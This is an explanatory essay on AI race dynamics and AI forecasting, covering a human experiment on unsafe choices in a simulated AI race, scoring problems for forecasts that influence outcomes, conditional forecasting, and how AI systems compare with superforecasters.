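People may not behave as they do in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each play a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. After the first five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

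The game puts strong pressure on a cautious player. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, but a player who always chose Safe against someone who always chose Unsafe would get only 5.4.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict what they chose. Data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that after an opponent chose Unsafe, a player who was level and had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next.

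The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and 27% higher odds in another (*p* = 0.113). Only the larger estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, and only narrowly. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimate was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. These are associations found after the planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

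The players are a limited model of AI companies. They made decisions alone over a few minutes, with small rewards and no regulators, customers or reputations to consider. They could see their opponent's exact position, which AI companies try to hide. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people take more risks than they would take alone. Its best-supported finding is that people act more recklessly when a rival does.

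Theory also suggests that falling behind leads to recklessness only under some conditions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model of rival states, a country that is behind uses risky technology if it is close to the leader and the two are very hostile to each other. If they are only moderately hostile, or the country is far behind, it does not use the technology unless it catches up.

### Scoring a forecast that changed the outcome

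The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. Suppose that when a forecaster states a probability *p*, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Stating 50% makes the true chance 50%, so the forecast is perfectly accurate, and the expected penalty is 0.25. Stating 100% makes the true chance 80%, so the forecast is too high, but the expected penalty is only 0.20. The forecaster scores better by exaggerating because doing so makes the outcome easier to predict.

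A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can score badly as a forecast. If forecasters give a disaster a 70% chance and the government responds by preventing it, their Brier score is 0.49 (lower is better). Someone who said 10% and had no influence gets 0.01. The warning was right about what would have happened without the government's action, but no one can tell that from the outcome alone.

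This problem is small for most forecasts that researchers have scored. One answer among hundreds in a survey or tournament has little influence, and organisers can keep answers private until the questions resolve. The problem matters more for predictions by company heads and for widely read scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

### Conditional forecasts

One remedy is to include people's reactions in the question. An organiser can ask when AGI will arrive if investment in AI halves by 2028, and when it will arrive otherwise. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions because governments need to know how their choices would change the outcome, which they can't learn from a single date.

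Conditional questions are hard to score because organisers have to cancel them when the condition is not met. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, an organiser needs about 300 questions to get 30 that can be scored. The difference between the forecasts with and without the condition matters most to a government, but organisers can never score it because only one of the two futures happens. If investment halves, for example, nobody finds out when AGI would have arrived otherwise.

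Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose AI progress has an equal chance of being strong or disappointing. Investment has a 10% chance of halving if progress is strong and a 50% chance if it is disappointing. The chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% with strong progress and 20% with disappointing progress, whether or not investment halves. The correct forecasts are then a 27% chance of AGI if investment halves and 46% if it does not. These forecasts differ because disappointing progress makes both an investment cut and later AGI more likely, but a government might wrongly conclude that cutting investment delays AGI.

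*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a possible solution, which is to add the other causes to the condition. A forecaster would then compare futures in which progress has been equally strong and only investment differs. Ten such yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. The result would still be wrong if the forecaster left out an important cause. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI systems can separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with the real economy.

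### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The benchmark tests forecasts on general questions, including some about economic data and some from prediction markets. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and it warned that this method becomes less reliable over time.

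Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which are more accurate. Good Judgment also complains that many questions, such as whether one footballer would outscore another at the World Cup, are unlike those its clients ask.

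Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the testers had shown it. Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast accurately, but it doesn't work for questions that have no market, including most questions about what would happen if investment halved. Good Judgment also cites the large lead professional forecasters had held over AI systems in Metaculus's quarterly contests. That point is now out of date, since a team of the ten best systems finished almost level with the professionals in summer 2026.

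Good results on ordinary questions do not yet show that AI systems are good at conditional ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and did not seem to fully understand them. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at such questions, but expected it to improve gradually. The Institute is preparing a new test.

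AI systems have also not shown that they can predict AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One miss is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI systems tend to expect progress too late, as superforecasters have on AI benchmarks since 2021.
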